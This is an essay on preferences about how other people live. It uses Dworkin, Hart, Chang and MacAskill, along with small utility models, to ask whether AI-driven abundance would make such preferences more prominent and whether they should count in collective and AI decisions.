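# Preferences about how other people live, and what AI should do with them when private wants are cheap

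## What counts as a preference about how other people live

People have preferences about their own lives and about how others live. They may care how a neighbour brings up a child, what strangers eat, or whom strangers marry. Philosophers call preferences about other people's lives external preferences. Political philosophers and economists have argued about them for decades. AI researchers have joined the argument more recently, because a machine that acts on what people want will encounter external preferences too.

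Ruth and Daniel are neighbours in an imagined society where machines make nearly everything at almost no cost. Both have the house, the medical care and the free time they want. Daniel keeps pigs in a closed shed and eats them, although pork grown from cells is free. No smell or noise reaches Ruth's house, but she wants him to stop. Daniel thinks Ruth wrongs her son by bringing him up without religion, and he wants the boy to go to church. More goods would not settle the quarrel, because each wants a change in the other's household.

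### Dworkin's distinction

The usual way of marking off such wishes comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about law school admissions in The New York Review of Books in February 1976. A personal preference is one for a person's "own enjoyment of some goods or opportunities". An external preference is one "for the assignment of goods and opportunities to others". The same person can hold both at once. Dworkin's example is a white applicant who favours a segregated law school because it improves the applicant's own chances of a place, and also out of contempt for black people. (Dworkin drew the line in order to argue that officials who add up preferences should leave the external ones out, but one can accept the line and reject the argument.)

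The *Preference* entry in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy has a plainer version, in which a personal preference is about what I do or get and an external preference is about what other people do or get. The word "do" matters because Ruth objects to Daniel's conduct and has no plan for reassigning his goods.

The dictionary also reports that critics doubt whether anyone can draw the line clearly. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the law professor Howard Chang (2000) points out that the line is unclear partly because Dworkin never specifies what counts as a "good". If living in a world without pig farms is a good that Ruth enjoys, then her wish is personal after all, and so is every other external preference. Chang proposes reading "good" narrowly, perhaps as covering only the sensory or physical experiences of the person who holds the preference.

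### An exact version

Economists can avoid the word by listing what happens to each person separately. The model in Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, has n people. Write xᵢ for what happens to person i, such as what they consume or which school they attend. An outcome for society is then the whole list:

x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Person i's utility, a number that measures how much i prefers one outcome to another, splits into two parts:

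uᵢ(x) = sᵢ(xᵢ) + oᵢ(x₋ᵢ)

Here x₋ᵢ is the list without i's own entry. The term sᵢ holds the personal preferences, which economists call self-regarding, and oᵢ holds the external ones, which they call other-regarding. Suppose Ruth's personal term has reached its ceiling of 10, and her external term is 0 while Daniel keeps pigs and 3 if he stops. Her utility is 10 now and would be 13 without the pigs. A second house would add nothing, so only a change in Daniel's entry can raise her utility.

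Not everyone's preferences split this way. Mori relies on Peter Fishburn's 1965 proof that the split exists exactly when a person does not care how their own outcome is correlated with the outcomes of others. For example, a coin toss could decide who gets a garden under either of two rules. Under the first, heads gives Ruth and Daniel a garden each and tails gives them nothing. Under the second, heads gives a garden to Ruth alone and tails gives one to Daniel alone. Each of them has an even chance of a garden under both rules, so the formula implies that Ruth is indifferent between them. If she minds having less than Daniel does, she will not be indifferent, and no pair of separate terms can represent her preferences.

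A second difficulty is that choices may not reveal the split even where it exists. Mori describes three people who must divide three houses, a, b and c. Person 1 has a utility of 2 with house a, 1 with b and 0 with c. This person could like a best and not care what the others get. But the same numbers fit someone who likes c best (0 for a, 1 for b, 2 for c) and whose feelings about what the others get are worth 2, 0 and −2 in the three cases. Choices can't distinguish the two because person 1 cannot leave house a without somebody else moving in. One extra, empty house would remove the ambiguity, because person 1 could then move while everyone else stayed put. External preferences are therefore easier to detect when some of what is available goes unused.

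### Kinds of external preference

An altruistic preference is a wish that others get what they themselves want. In the formula, Ruth's term about others goes up when Daniel's own term goes up. Altruism can favor some people over others. Chang describes a white man who takes some pleasure in the success of black people and more in the success of other whites. A hostile preference is the reverse, so Ruth's term about others goes down when Daniel's own term goes up. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Chang quotes, listed "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" as hostile preferences.

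Paternalistic and moralistic preferences are about what other people do or get, whatever those people think of it. A paternalistic preference is a wish that others get what one thinks is good for them, even against their own choice. A moralistic preference is a wish that others live by one's own moral standards, whether or not they benefit. The formula does not distinguish the two, because they differ in the reason for the wish. Daniel may want Ruth's son in church for the sake of the boy's soul, which is paternalistic, or because he thinks everyone owes God worship, which is moralistic, and he may well not know which reason is his.

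Economists use "paternalistic" more broadly, for any preference about what another person gets that doesn't just follow that person's own preferences. Mori cites a 2007 experiment by Jacobsson and colleagues, in which subjects preferred giving others a treatment to giving them cash, as evidence that people have such preferences about health. Paternalism can also concern risk alone. A car passenger and the state both want the passenger to escape injury, but the state requires a seat belt that the passenger would rather not wear.

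Preferences about relative standing are wishes to have more than others, or at least no less. They are the ones that do not fit the additive formula, because they depend on how one's own entry compares with other people's. They often resemble envy, but someone who wants the largest house on the street may bear the neighbours no ill will.

Dworkin's own list was shorter and divided preferences differently, into altruistic, moralistic and political ones. In one of Dworkin's examples, a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Some people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes, and others because they think the theatre immoral. Political preferences follow from a theory about who should get what, as when racists want scarce medicine to go to a white patient ahead of a sicker black one. The political category overlaps the others but also includes preferences they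 leave out, such as a wish that strangers have equal incomes, which need not rest on any view about how those strangers should live.

### Smoke, distress and company

Many complaints about other people's conduct express personal preferences, not external ones. Economists speak of an externality when one party's activity affects another without agreement or payment, and *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) defines the externalities of AI systems the same way. If smoke from Daniel's chimney gets into Ruth's lungs, it changes her own entry in the list. Her wish that he put out the fire is a personal preference, although only Daniel can satisfy it. A good air filter would end that complaint, but not her complaint about the pigs.

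Distress makes this distinction harder to draw. Chang recounts a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a despised minority lives near a prejudiced majority, which finds "even the knowledge of its presence" disagreeable. The majority's discomfort is real, but if it goes into their own entries, any disapproval becomes an externality once it is strong enough. A remark in Dworkin's 1981 essay *Is There a Right to Pornography?* suggests testing whether the feeling would exist without the moral condemnation. Ruth coughs whatever she thinks of wood fires, but she would stop minding the shed if she came to believe that pigs feel nothing. So the smoke is a felt externality, while her distress about the shed is disapproval, no matter how strong it is.

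The test does not always give an answer. Someone may dislike nude posters on the way to the grocer purely as a matter of taste about their own surroundings, which Dworkin compared to liking pink sunsets but not pink houses in Belgravia. Dworkin doubted that many people objected only for this reason. For some, a major part of the offence is being reminded of what their neighbours are like and what those neighbours get away with. He did not think better information would help, because the words people use for motives, including their own, are too coarse to distinguish one motive from another.

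Other preferences are about the company a person keeps. A Welsh speaker who wants Welsh-speaking neighbours wants friends, conversation and a shop where they can use the language. This preference is personal, though it depends on what others do. Any willing group of Welsh speakers would satisfy it, and the person need not care what people speak elsewhere. Dworkin's white student who wants only white classmates also seems to have a preference about the company they keep, but Dworkin calls it "parasitic upon external preferences" because racist convictions or contempt usually lie behind it. The wish for Welsh-speaking neighbours would be parasitic in the same way if it came from contempt for English speakers.

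Dworkin also counted kinder preferences as external, such as a person's wish to have less of some good provided that others get more. Chang thinks this is too broad, because people may let their morals shape how they themselves live, and a preference becomes external only when it is about how others live. Chang's rule seems better, since without it a vegetarian's choice of dinner would count as a preference about other people.

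### Six examples

| The wish | Where it belongs | What would change the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant wants the bar downstairs to close at midnight | Personal: the noise reaches the bedroom | The tenant would still object if the bar were soundproof |
| A woman wants her brother to get the job he hopes for | External, altruistic | She lives on his wages |
| A father wants his adult son to give up gambling, which the son enjoys | External, paternalistic | The father pays the son's debts |
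| A man wants nobody anywhere to read pornography at home | External, moralistic | He objects only because he thinks the reading leads to violence |
| A man wants the largest house on the street | External, about relative standing | He has nine children and only wants the rooms |
| A woman wants all factory farms closed | External, moralistic | The animals have claims of their own |

Even the classification of the brother's job is open to argument. Harsanyi's early work counted concern for family and friends among a person's "personal preferences", so "personal" has not always had the meaning Dworkin gave it.

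The last row is much harder. Ruth would say that the table misdescribes her, because she is speaking for the pigs rather than expressing a taste about how Daniel lives. Whether she is right depends on whether pigs are moral patients, meaning beings whose treatment matters for their own sake and not merely because of its effects on somebody else. If they are, the list x should have included an entry for each pig. The shed is then an ordinary externality that harms the pigs as smoke harms people's lungs, and Ruth is only reporting it. If pigs are not moral patients, her objection is only a dislike of what Daniel eats.

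In July 1976, Dworkin answered readers' letters in The New York Review of Books. One reader had objected that any argument for charity must depend on external preferences. Dworkin replied that appealing to a moral claim is very different from appealing to the fact that many people accept it. Ruth can argue that "it is wrong to make pigs suffer", which is a moral claim that a poll can neither strengthen nor weaken. She can also argue that "most of the street wants the shed closed", which appeals to external preferences. Dworkin added that there is nothing wrong with holding external preferences, and that nobody could be a liberal without some.

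But anyone with a moralistic preference can make the same defense. Daniel will say that he speaks for Ruth's son, or for God. The man who wants nobody to read pornography will say that he is stating a truth about human dignity. Both may be as sincere as Ruth, so it matters more whether a being other than the speaker is subjected to the treatment, whether that being counts morally, and whether it has agreed. An adult who reads pornography at home has agreed. Ruth's son certainly counts but is too young for his agreement to settle much, so Ruth and Daniel can both claim to speak for him. People dispute whether the pigs count at all. To finish sorting these wishes, we therefore have to answer some of the moral questions that the sorting seemed to postpone.

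### Why an AI system has to take a position

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. He lists the preferences of evil individuals, and preferences about relative standing, among the problems still to solve. Ruth's wish about the pigs and Daniel's about the boy are also human preferences. Unless the designers make a rule about such wishes, the machine will give them the same full weight as any others, and to make a rule the designers must decide which wishes to drop. In slides for a talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell proposes to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy. That would not exclude Ruth's wish or Daniel's, since neither of them is trying to make anyone worse off.

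Designers also can't read the personal part directly off their data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates preferences about one's own welfare from preferences about what is best overall, and both of these from "elicited" preferences, meaning whatever an alignment technique happens to collect. A user who marks an answer as good may want that answer for themselves, or may think other people ought to hear it. The people these wishes are about have the most at stake. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* critiques one plan for building an AI's goal out of everyone's wishes. It warns that the AI may adopt preferences about a person who has no meaningful influence over those preferences. Daniel would be in that position if enough people felt as Ruth does.

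## Whether abundance leaves these conflicts behind

How often a machine will meet wishes like Ruth's and Daniel's depends on what else people still have to quarrel about. A simple argument suggests that abundance will leave them little else:

1. People can largely satisfy their personal preferences, because each further good adds less than the last.
2. AI makes those goods cheap.
3. Getting other people to live as one wishes does not become cheap in the same way.
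4. So wishes about how others live make up a growing share of human conflict.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse on whether people with advanced AI would steer towards a very good future, gives a more cheerful version. Most people have both selfish and altruistic wishes. The selfish ones usually show "rapidly diminishing marginal utility", meaning that each extra unit spent on oneself is worth much less than the last. The value of spending on altruistic wishes falls more slowly, or not at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse write this as U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where x is goods for oneself, y is goods for others, and f is a curve that flattens out. For example, if f(x) = 20√x and every good costs 1, someone with an income of 100 spends all of it on themselves, while someone with 10,000 still spends only 100 on themselves and the other 9,900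 on others.

But the arithmetic is the same whether or not y is kind, so if people have different motives, the argument for a generous future becomes an argument for a meddlesome one. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the leftover money goes to the wishes whose value flattens most slowly as spending rises, and these may be ideological. A man who wants nobody anywhere to read pornography could spend his 9,900 on trying to stop it.

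The conclusion is about the share of disputes that concern how people live, which can grow even if the number of those disputes stays the same. Suppose a town has 100 disputes, 60 over money and 40 over how people live. If abundance settles 50 of the disputes over money, disputes over how people live rise from 40% of the total to 80%, even though there are still 40 of them and people are no angrier than before.

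### Which wishes stay expensive

Abundance makes some external preferences easier to satisfy. Altruistic wishes are the clearest case, since the machines that feed strangers also satisfy everyone who wants strangers to have enough to eat. Technology can even satisfy some moralistic wishes by accident. Free pork grown from cells would presumably lead fewer people to keep pigs, although it has not changed Daniel's mind. The wishes that remain hard to satisfy are mostly paternalistic, moralistic or about rank.

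Preferences about how other people live stay hard to satisfy because they need another person's cooperation. AI can build Ruth a second house without asking anyone, but to close the shed it must either get Daniel's agreement or act without it. AI might make it easy to act without his agreement, by watching, persuading or compelling people, but then Ruth and Daniel would fight over who controls the AI.

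Abundance might also widen the disagreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people today agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy partly because these help with almost any goal. Once people have all they can use, they may turn to the things they want for their own sake, and they may agree much less about those. People also conform because they need to trade and get along with others. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A community that could make everything it needed would have less to fear from its neighbours' disapproval, though it could still face stronger pressure, as the Mormons did from the federal government.

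### A model of what Ruth would pay

A small model shows when wealth makes people readier to pay for changes in other people's lives. Someone has income c and gets utility u(c) from spending it on themselves. A practice of other people's costs them a fixed amount of utility, d. The most they would pay to end it is the sum w that leaves them exactly as well off as they were with the practice:

u(c − w) = u(c) − d

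The answer depends on how quickly u flattens. If it does not flatten at all, so that u(c) = c, then w = d. The share of income paid is d/c, which falls as people get richer. If u(c) = ln c, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, the share is 1 − e^(−d) at every income. If u(c) = −1/c, utility climbs towards a ceiling of zero without ever reaching it. Then 1/(c − w) = 1/c + d, and the share works out as dc/(1 + dc), which rises towards the whole of income. With d = 0.01:

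| Utility from own consumption | Share paid at c = 1 | At c = 100 | At c = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| ln c | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| −1/c | 1% | 50% | 99% |

The bottom right figure means that Ruth, with an income of 10,000, would give up about 9,901 to be rid of Daniel's shed and live on 99. She minds the shed no more than she did when she was poor, but she has no better use for the money. In this version of the model, her own consumption is worth −0.0001 to her at 10,000 and about −0.0101 at 99. The last 9,901 therefore adds only 0.01, which is as much as the shed takes away.

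Daniel has run out of them too. If losing his pigs would lower his utility by k, the same formula, with k in place of d, gives what he would pay to keep them. If the two have equal incomes, whoever minds more would pay more and so win an auction over the shed, however rich they both are.

It can, however, change whether Ruth is able to buy Daniel out. Suppose the shed lowers her utility by 0.02, giving it up would lower his by 0.01, and each gets utility −1/c from consuming c. When each has an income of 1, she would pay up to 0.0196 and he would accept anything above 0.0101, so they can make a deal. When each has 100, she would pay up to 67, but no sum is large enough for him, because even infinite wealth would raise his utility from consumption by only 0.01, which is just what he would lose. Money therefore can't settle the dispute when they are rich, even though Ruth minds twice as much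 as Daniel does, and any deal would have to involve something other than goods. With logarithmic utility, they could make a deal at every income.

The model holds d fixed, although Ruth's feelings about pigs might change once she has more time to think about them. It also treats everything a person might want privately as a single good whose value levels off at one rate, and it assumes that money can end the practice. Most importantly, its results depend on the shape of u at incomes far above any economists have been able to study.

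At today's incomes the evidence does not favour the bottom row. Economists use an elasticity to measure how willingness to pay responds to income. It is the percentage by which the sum people would pay rises when their income rises by 1%. For a small d, the three rows of the table have elasticities of 0, 1 and 2, and the sum rises as a share of income only if the elasticity is above 1. In *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023) gathered 735 pairs of incomes and payments from 396 studies of what people said they would pay for ecosystem services, the benefits that nature provides. They found an elasticity of about 0.6. At that rate a hundredfold rise in income would multiply the sum by about 16 and cut its share of income to about a sixth of its earlier level. The comparison is loose because people want a forest partly as somewhere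 to walk, so their wish for it is partly personal.

Charity seems closer to the middle row. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a paper on things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, suggests that people today spend a roughly fixed fraction of their resources on them. Its evidence is that people rarely give more when they learn that some charities do huge amounts of good per dollar. This shows how people respond to a lower price of doing good, and tells us less about how they would respond to great wealth. The steep rise in the bottom row is therefore possible, but nobody has observed it.

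### Whether richer voters care more about values

Surveys give a more direct check, but over a narrower range of incomes. In *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025) argue that American voters put more weight on values, relative to material concerns, as their incomes rise. In their survey, described in their 2023 working paper, 1,198 US respondents gave their positions on ten issues and then divided 100 points among the issues according to how much each would affect their vote. Five issues were social (immigration, affirmative action and minorities, free speech and cancel culture, abortion, and LGBTQ rights), and five were economic, such as health care and the minimum wage. The weight on each social issue was 1.1 points higher in the highest income category ($150,000 or more a year) than in the lowest (below $10,000), an increase of about 13% from a base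 of 8.4.

That effect is modest. Multiplied by five, it means that the poorest respondents give social issues about 42 points and the richest give them between 47 and 48, so even the richest give economic issues slightly more than half. The gap between the least and most religious respondents was nearly three times as large as the gap between the poorest and richest. If the trend continued with the logarithm of income, which is a reckless assumption, a thousandfold rise in everybody's income would raise the average for social issues from 45 points to about 58.

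The survey also compares different people at one moment, in one rich country, with a sample that was not nationally representative. It cannot show what happens when a whole society gets richer. Because everyone had exactly 100 points to give, it also cannot distinguish caring more about social issues from caring less about economic ones.

Social issues also don't correspond exactly to external preferences. Abortion law is personal for a woman who may need an abortion, and affirmative action is partly personal for anyone applying for a place. Some of the economic issues are external for many voters. For example, a well-off professional may want a higher minimum wage for other people.

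Enke and colleagues warn that diminishing returns to money do not by themselves guarantee that values will matter more to voters as they get richer. A rich voter cares less about each extra dollar but has more dollars at stake in tax policy, and these two effects work in opposite directions.

A much larger study found almost no difference between the political priorities of rich and poor. Tausanovitch and Holliday (2025), in *Income, education, and policy priorities*, used a survey in which 494,169 Americans each made ten choices between two randomly assembled sets of political outcomes. One set might include government-run health care and the other a path to citizenship for people brought to the country as children, so respondents often had to give up one thing they wanted to get another. The researchers also knew where each respondent stood on 44 policies, so they could measure how much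 each policy affected the choices of its supporters and opponents without asking people what mattered to them, which people find hard to judge. Between households earning under $50,000 and those earning over $100,000, these effects correlated at 0.9 among supporters and 0.93 among opponents. Tausanovitch and Holliday conclude that values "do not appear to be 'luxury goods'", and they cite Enke and colleagues.

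The two results conflict less than they appear to. A high correlation means that rich and poor rank the issues in much the same way, which they could still do if the rich gave every social issue 13% more weight. Together, the studies are consistent with a small effect of income on priorities and make a large one unlikely over the range of incomes in the United States today.

### Postmaterialism

The idea that security frees people to care about other things is older than either survey. In *Changing values among western publics*, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart called values "materialist" if they stress economic and physical security, and "post-materialist" if they stress autonomy and self-expression. He argued that people form their priorities when young, so each generation reflects the conditions it grew up in. In surveys of six West European societies in 1970, materialists outnumbered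 post-materialists by twelve to one among people aged 65 or older. Among people born after the Second World War, post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists.

This supports the claim that material wants come to matter less, but it gives less support to the claim that people then turn to how others live. Someone who values autonomy and self-expression has a reason to leave the neighbours alone, so a secure society might argue more about values and interfere less. But people who believe in autonomy can also hold strong external preferences. They may want Daniel's church to let its members leave, or religious parents to teach their children about other ways of life.

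Societies also don't all change in the same direction. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a study, which they had not vetted, on attitudes to issues such as homosexuality, divorce and abortion. In that study, acceptance grew over the past 40 years in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but held steady or fell in Africa and Asia. If that is right, arguments over how people should live could ease within some rich countries while attitudes in different regions move further apart.

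Recent evidence on Inglehart's theory is mixed. *Materialist and Postmaterialist Value Trajectories and Its Determining Factors* (2025), a conference paper, uses survey waves from 1990 to 2022 to study people born between 1991 and 2000 in 24 post-communist countries. In most of these countries, post-materialist values have grown stronger. But *Trajectories of the Value (re)Production in the First Post-Communist Generation* (2025), from the same conference, reports life-history interviews with people of the same age in six countries, including Lithuania and Kyrgyzstan. Its findings challenge the theory.

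Wealth is not the same as security. Fortin-Rittberger, Tepliakova and Zwittlinger, in *Investigating Contextual Explanations for the Gender-Generation Gap in Europe*, argue that researchers often use rising GDP as a proxy for security, although it doesn't capture the experience of younger people, especially young men. When a critic treated movement away from post-materialist values as a refutation of Inglehart's theory, Inglehart (2016) replied in *After Postmaterialism* that the theory had never predicted a shift toward those values under all economic and social conditions. So if machines produce plenty but people fear losing their share of it, the theory gives no reason to expect post-materialist values to spread.

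### Personal wants that keep growing

The claim that people can largely satisfy their private wants may also be false. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a selfish wish that grows in step with resources is coherent. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. MacAskill gives the example of people "collecting galaxies like stamps" in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a short summary of the essay. Two such collectors would quarrel over property, as people do now, but on a larger scale.

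Forethought's paper on moral public goods gives an example of such a world, in which ten billion people have $10,000 each. Each person spends $400 on basics such as food and shelter, where returns diminish steeply. Unless they can coordinate, each spends the remaining $9,600 on another personal preference, creating simulations of themselves that nobody else values, and they spend nothing on their wishes about other people.

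Few people today want a thousand copies of themselves, but Forethought's paper gives a reason why such a minority could decide what most resources are used for. People who are satisfied once they have enough would trade away most of their distant, uncertain resources for a smaller, safer amount close to home. People who always want more would take the other side of those trades and end up owning most of the total. Most people could still live contentedly on the small remainder.

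The behaviour of very rich people is the nearest thing to a test, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use it as evidence against the optimistic version of the argument. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. The giving figure is a rough estimate based on the roughly $190 billion that everyone worth more than $30 million gave in 2022. MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute about a quarter of that to billionaires because billionaires hold about a quarter of the group's wealth.

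Billionaires reinvest most of what they earn, so the 6% of income they give away is less damning than it looks. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that giving makes up perhaps 20 to 50% of billionaires' spending, which is closer to what one would expect if the abundance argument were right. Charity is also a poor measure of external preferences, because some gifts are meant to raise the giver's status, while lobbying for a ban on something doesn't count as giving. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that great wealth by itself turns most people's attention to others.

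Other private wants stay unsatisfied because the supply of the thing wanted is fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Machines could strike perfect copies, but the number of Roman originals would not increase.

Rank is scarce in a stricter way. If two neighbours each want the largest house on the street, doubling the size of both houses doesn't change which is larger. People often rightly cite such goods against the idea that abundance could end scarcity. Wishes about rank are also external, so the conflicts they cause support the conclusion that quarrels about other people would remain. These conflicts are easier to escape than Ruth's quarrel with Daniel, since the man with the second-largest house could move to a street of smaller ones.

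### Doubts about abundance, and about who gets it

In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib doubt that a "post-scarcity" society will ever arrive. Even if a person's wants have a ceiling, that person may approach it forever without reaching it, and would then still prefer some additional goods to others. This is a fair objection to the idea that prices would lose their meaning, but it doesn't undermine the argument about external preferences, which only requires personal wants to count for less. In the bottom row of the table, Ruth never reaches her ceiling either, but she would give up nearly everything to have the shed closed.

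Their other, more damaging doubt is that population may grow along with production, so the average person may not be astronomically richer than people are today. Suppose output rises 10,000-fold and population 1,000-fold. Income per person then rises only tenfold, and with utility of −1/c the share that Ruth would pay rises from 1% to about 9%, rather than to 99%.

Goldstein and Salib also think that people who always want more resources can still gain by trading. One civilisation might specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, and both would end up with more. That gives people who want to collect galaxies a reason to cooperate, though they'd still have to agree on how to divide the galaxies.

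The argument also assumes that abundance reaches everyone. When MacAskill and Moorhouse write of people becoming millions or billions of times richer, they mean the people who decide how society goes. They also expect human labour to lose its economic value. Anyone without property would then depend on what governments or owners chose to give them, and dividing the wealth could become the largest conflict.

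Unequal wealth would also change how quarrels over other people's lives end. Suppose Daniel has an income of 1 and Ruth has an income of 10,000, both get utility of −1/c from consuming c, and whether the shed stays open is worth 0.01 units of utility to each. Ruth would pay up to 9,901 to close it and Daniel would accept 0.0102 to give it up, so she could buy him out for about a millionth of her income. If their incomes were swapped, nothing she could offer would persuade him to give up his pigs.

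## Whether preferences about others should count in a collective decision

If Ruth and Daniel cannot agree on a price, the town may have to decide about the shed. It could hold a vote, or a planner could add up what all the residents want and choose the policy that satisfies them best. Most residents have never been near the shed, and it is not obvious that their feelings about it should count.

Dworkin thought they did not. His subject was utilitarianism, in the version on which the best policy satisfies the most preferences, with stronger preferences counting for more. He thought it could justify most ordinary laws, but only after external preferences had come out of the sum. In steps, the argument that Chang quotes from Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) is this:

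1. A collective decision should treat people as equals. Utilitarianism appeals to us because it seems to do so, by giving everyone's wishes the same weight.
2. If external preferences count, a person's chance of getting something depends partly on how far others like or respect that person's way of life.
3. A decision that depends on this does not treat the person as an equal.
4. So collective decisions should leave external preferences out, or rights should guard people against them.

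A ballot does not show why someone voted as they did, so votes based on external preferences, meaning preferences about what other people do or have, cannot be identified and excluded. Dworkin's solution was to give people rights to certain liberties, such as free speech and the choice of sexual partners, that a majority cannot vote away, because external preferences would probably decide any vote on those liberties.

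In his example, a town can afford either a pool or a theatre. Suppose it has 100 residents whose wishes are all equally strong. Thirty would swim, 40 would attend plays and 30 would use neither building. Among the 30 who would use neither, 20 want the theatre suppressed as immoral and 10 don't care. Personal preferences favour the theatre by 40 to 30. If external preferences count too, the pool wins by 50 to 40. The town then builds the pool, which fewer residents would use, because 20 people who would use neither building disapprove of plays.

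Dworkin called counting preferences about others a form of "double counting". In an example from The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, my wish to be rich and yours should both count, but my wish that you be poor should not.

### Hart's objection

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw nothing wrong with counting preferences about others. In *Between Utility and Rights*, a 1979 essay that Nino (1992) reprinted in *Rights*, Hart contrasted this with real double counting, in which a Brahmin gets two votes and an Untouchable gets one. In the town, each of the 50 residents who back the pool adds only one to the total. Ignoring 20 of them would be "undercounting", which is no fairer.

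Hart was thinking of non-swimmers who support the pool for the swimmers' sake. The phrase "double counting" makes some sense in that case, since the non-swimmers are supporting somebody else's wish. But the 20 who object to plays are not supporting anyone else's wish. The phrase fits worst for hostile external preferences, which are the ones people most want to exclude.

Hart also did not think that losing such a vote means being treated as inferior. The message to the losers may only be "You and your supporters are too few", and in a working democracy they can go on arguing. English campaigners for legalising homosexual relationships did so, and won in 1967 after several defeats. A majority may think people mistaken or sinful and still regard them as equals. It may even act out of concern for them, as Daniel presumably does when he wants Ruth's son in church.

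Hart's most telling argument compares unequal voting with a ban on worship. If everybody got the Brahmin's extra vote, or nobody did, the wrong would disappear. But if a tyrant who had banned one religion went on to ban them all, everyone would be treated equally and the wrong would be greater. The wrong in banning worship is therefore the loss of liberty, and Hart thought some liberties too precious to depend on any count of preferences, however fair. Personal preferences threaten these liberties too, as when people want to silence a speaker who is bad for business.

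Rights that rest only on Dworkin's argument would also depend on how prejudiced people are. People in a town that grew more tolerant would have fewer such rights, and the argument gives people no rights against a tyrant who never claimed to be adding up preferences. Dworkin could accept much of this, since he had described the argument as only one possible ground for rights.

### Dworkin's reply

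Dworkin answered Hart at length in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, and that part of the essay later appeared on its own as "Rights as Trumps". The title means that a right beats a collective goal as a trump beats an ordinary card, so officials must respect the right even if the community as a whole would be better off without it.

Dworkin did not insist on the phrase "double counting", which he said was meant only to summarise the argument. But he rejected the charge of undercounting because preferences, unlike votes, don't run out. Someone who casts their only vote for a neighbour's benefit has none left, and could fairly complain if officials threw it away. But a resident who wants the theatre suppressed also has wishes about roads, schools and taxes, and these still count in full.

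He then imagined a constitution that gives Sarah's preferences twice the weight of anyone else's, which no utilitarian would accept. But he also supposed a neutral constitution in a society where many people love Sarah. If she and Tom want the same garden, and it is worth 10 to her and 14 to him, Tom gets it when only their own wishes count. If 50 people who love Sarah would each gain 0.2 from her getting it, her total rises to 20, the same as if the constitution had counted her preferences twice.

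The reverse happens to the playgoers. With the 20 objectors included, the theatre loses by 10. It would lose by the same margin, 30 to 20, if the town ignored the objectors and counted each playgoer as half a person. This seems to be a fair measure of what Dworkin was complaining about, and it does not require counting anybody's preference twice.

Dworkin thought utilitarians contradict themselves if they count the objectors' preferences, even if they reply that counting someone's disappointment is not the same as endorsing that person's opinion. Take a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews fewer. If everyone's preferences matter equally, as utilitarians hold, then the Nazi's view of justice is false and officials should work to defeat it. They cannot also have a duty to satisfy his preference as diligently as they would satisfy a taste for poetry. Dworkin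 applied the same argument to moral disapproval. Some people want others' sexual tastes to count for less because they consider those tastes degrading. A utilitarian who rejects that reason for giving the tastes less weight cannot then count the preferences based on it.

"Contradiction" is probably too strong. As Chang observes, someone can think a theory is false, argue against it and still believe in counting the wishes of those who hold it. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) adds that if a Nazi theory won such a count, it would win on utilitarian grounds, which would undercut the Nazi's claim that it is true. Dworkin allowed that a utilitarian could consistently count Nazi preferences when a community is only choosing its constitution. His objection was to utilitarianism as a complete theory of justice.

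Counting every conviction still has awkward practical consequences. Chang describes the utilitarian who does so as partly a pollster, who makes some people's lives worse to please believers in a theory the utilitarian rejects. Dworkin's answer to Hart about what defeat implies also still holds. Playgoers who go without a theatre because the site is a fire risk have lost only to other people's safety, but if the theatre is rejected only because the objectors' preferences were counted, the playgoers go without it because others find their pleasures disgusting.

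*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* raises the worry that the argument would create so many rights that the idea of a right would become trivial. It would be strange, for example, to say that 40 people have a right to a theatre. A council could avoid this by leaving the objectors out of the sum without giving the playgoers a right to anything.

### Excluding only some external preferences

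Someone who agrees with Hart about the counting may still want to reject the nastiest preferences. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Chang discusses, compared two ways a poor person might gain at a rich person's expense. Suppose the poor person's utility starts at 4 and the rich person's at 10. A tax could bring them to 8 and 7, and so could letting the poor person torture the rich one. If only utilities matter, the two policies are equally good.

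The philosopher R. M. Hare thought such cases too far-fetched to worry about. He said no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang replies that the desire need not be intense if enough people share it. Suppose each member of a minority would lose 1,000 by expulsion and each member of the majority would gain 1. The total gain exceeds the total loss once the majority is more than 1,000 times as large as the minority. Counting the majority's pleasure at a hundredth of its strength only raises the threshold to 100,000 times, so Chang concludes that such preferences should get no weight at all.

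Harsanyi also proposed giving hostile preferences no weight. In his view, our obligations to satisfy other people's wishes come from general goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help that person hurt another. A spiteful person remains a member of the moral community, but the spiteful part of their personality doesn't count. Harsanyi excludes less than Dworkin does, because he still counts preferences that come from love of family and friends.

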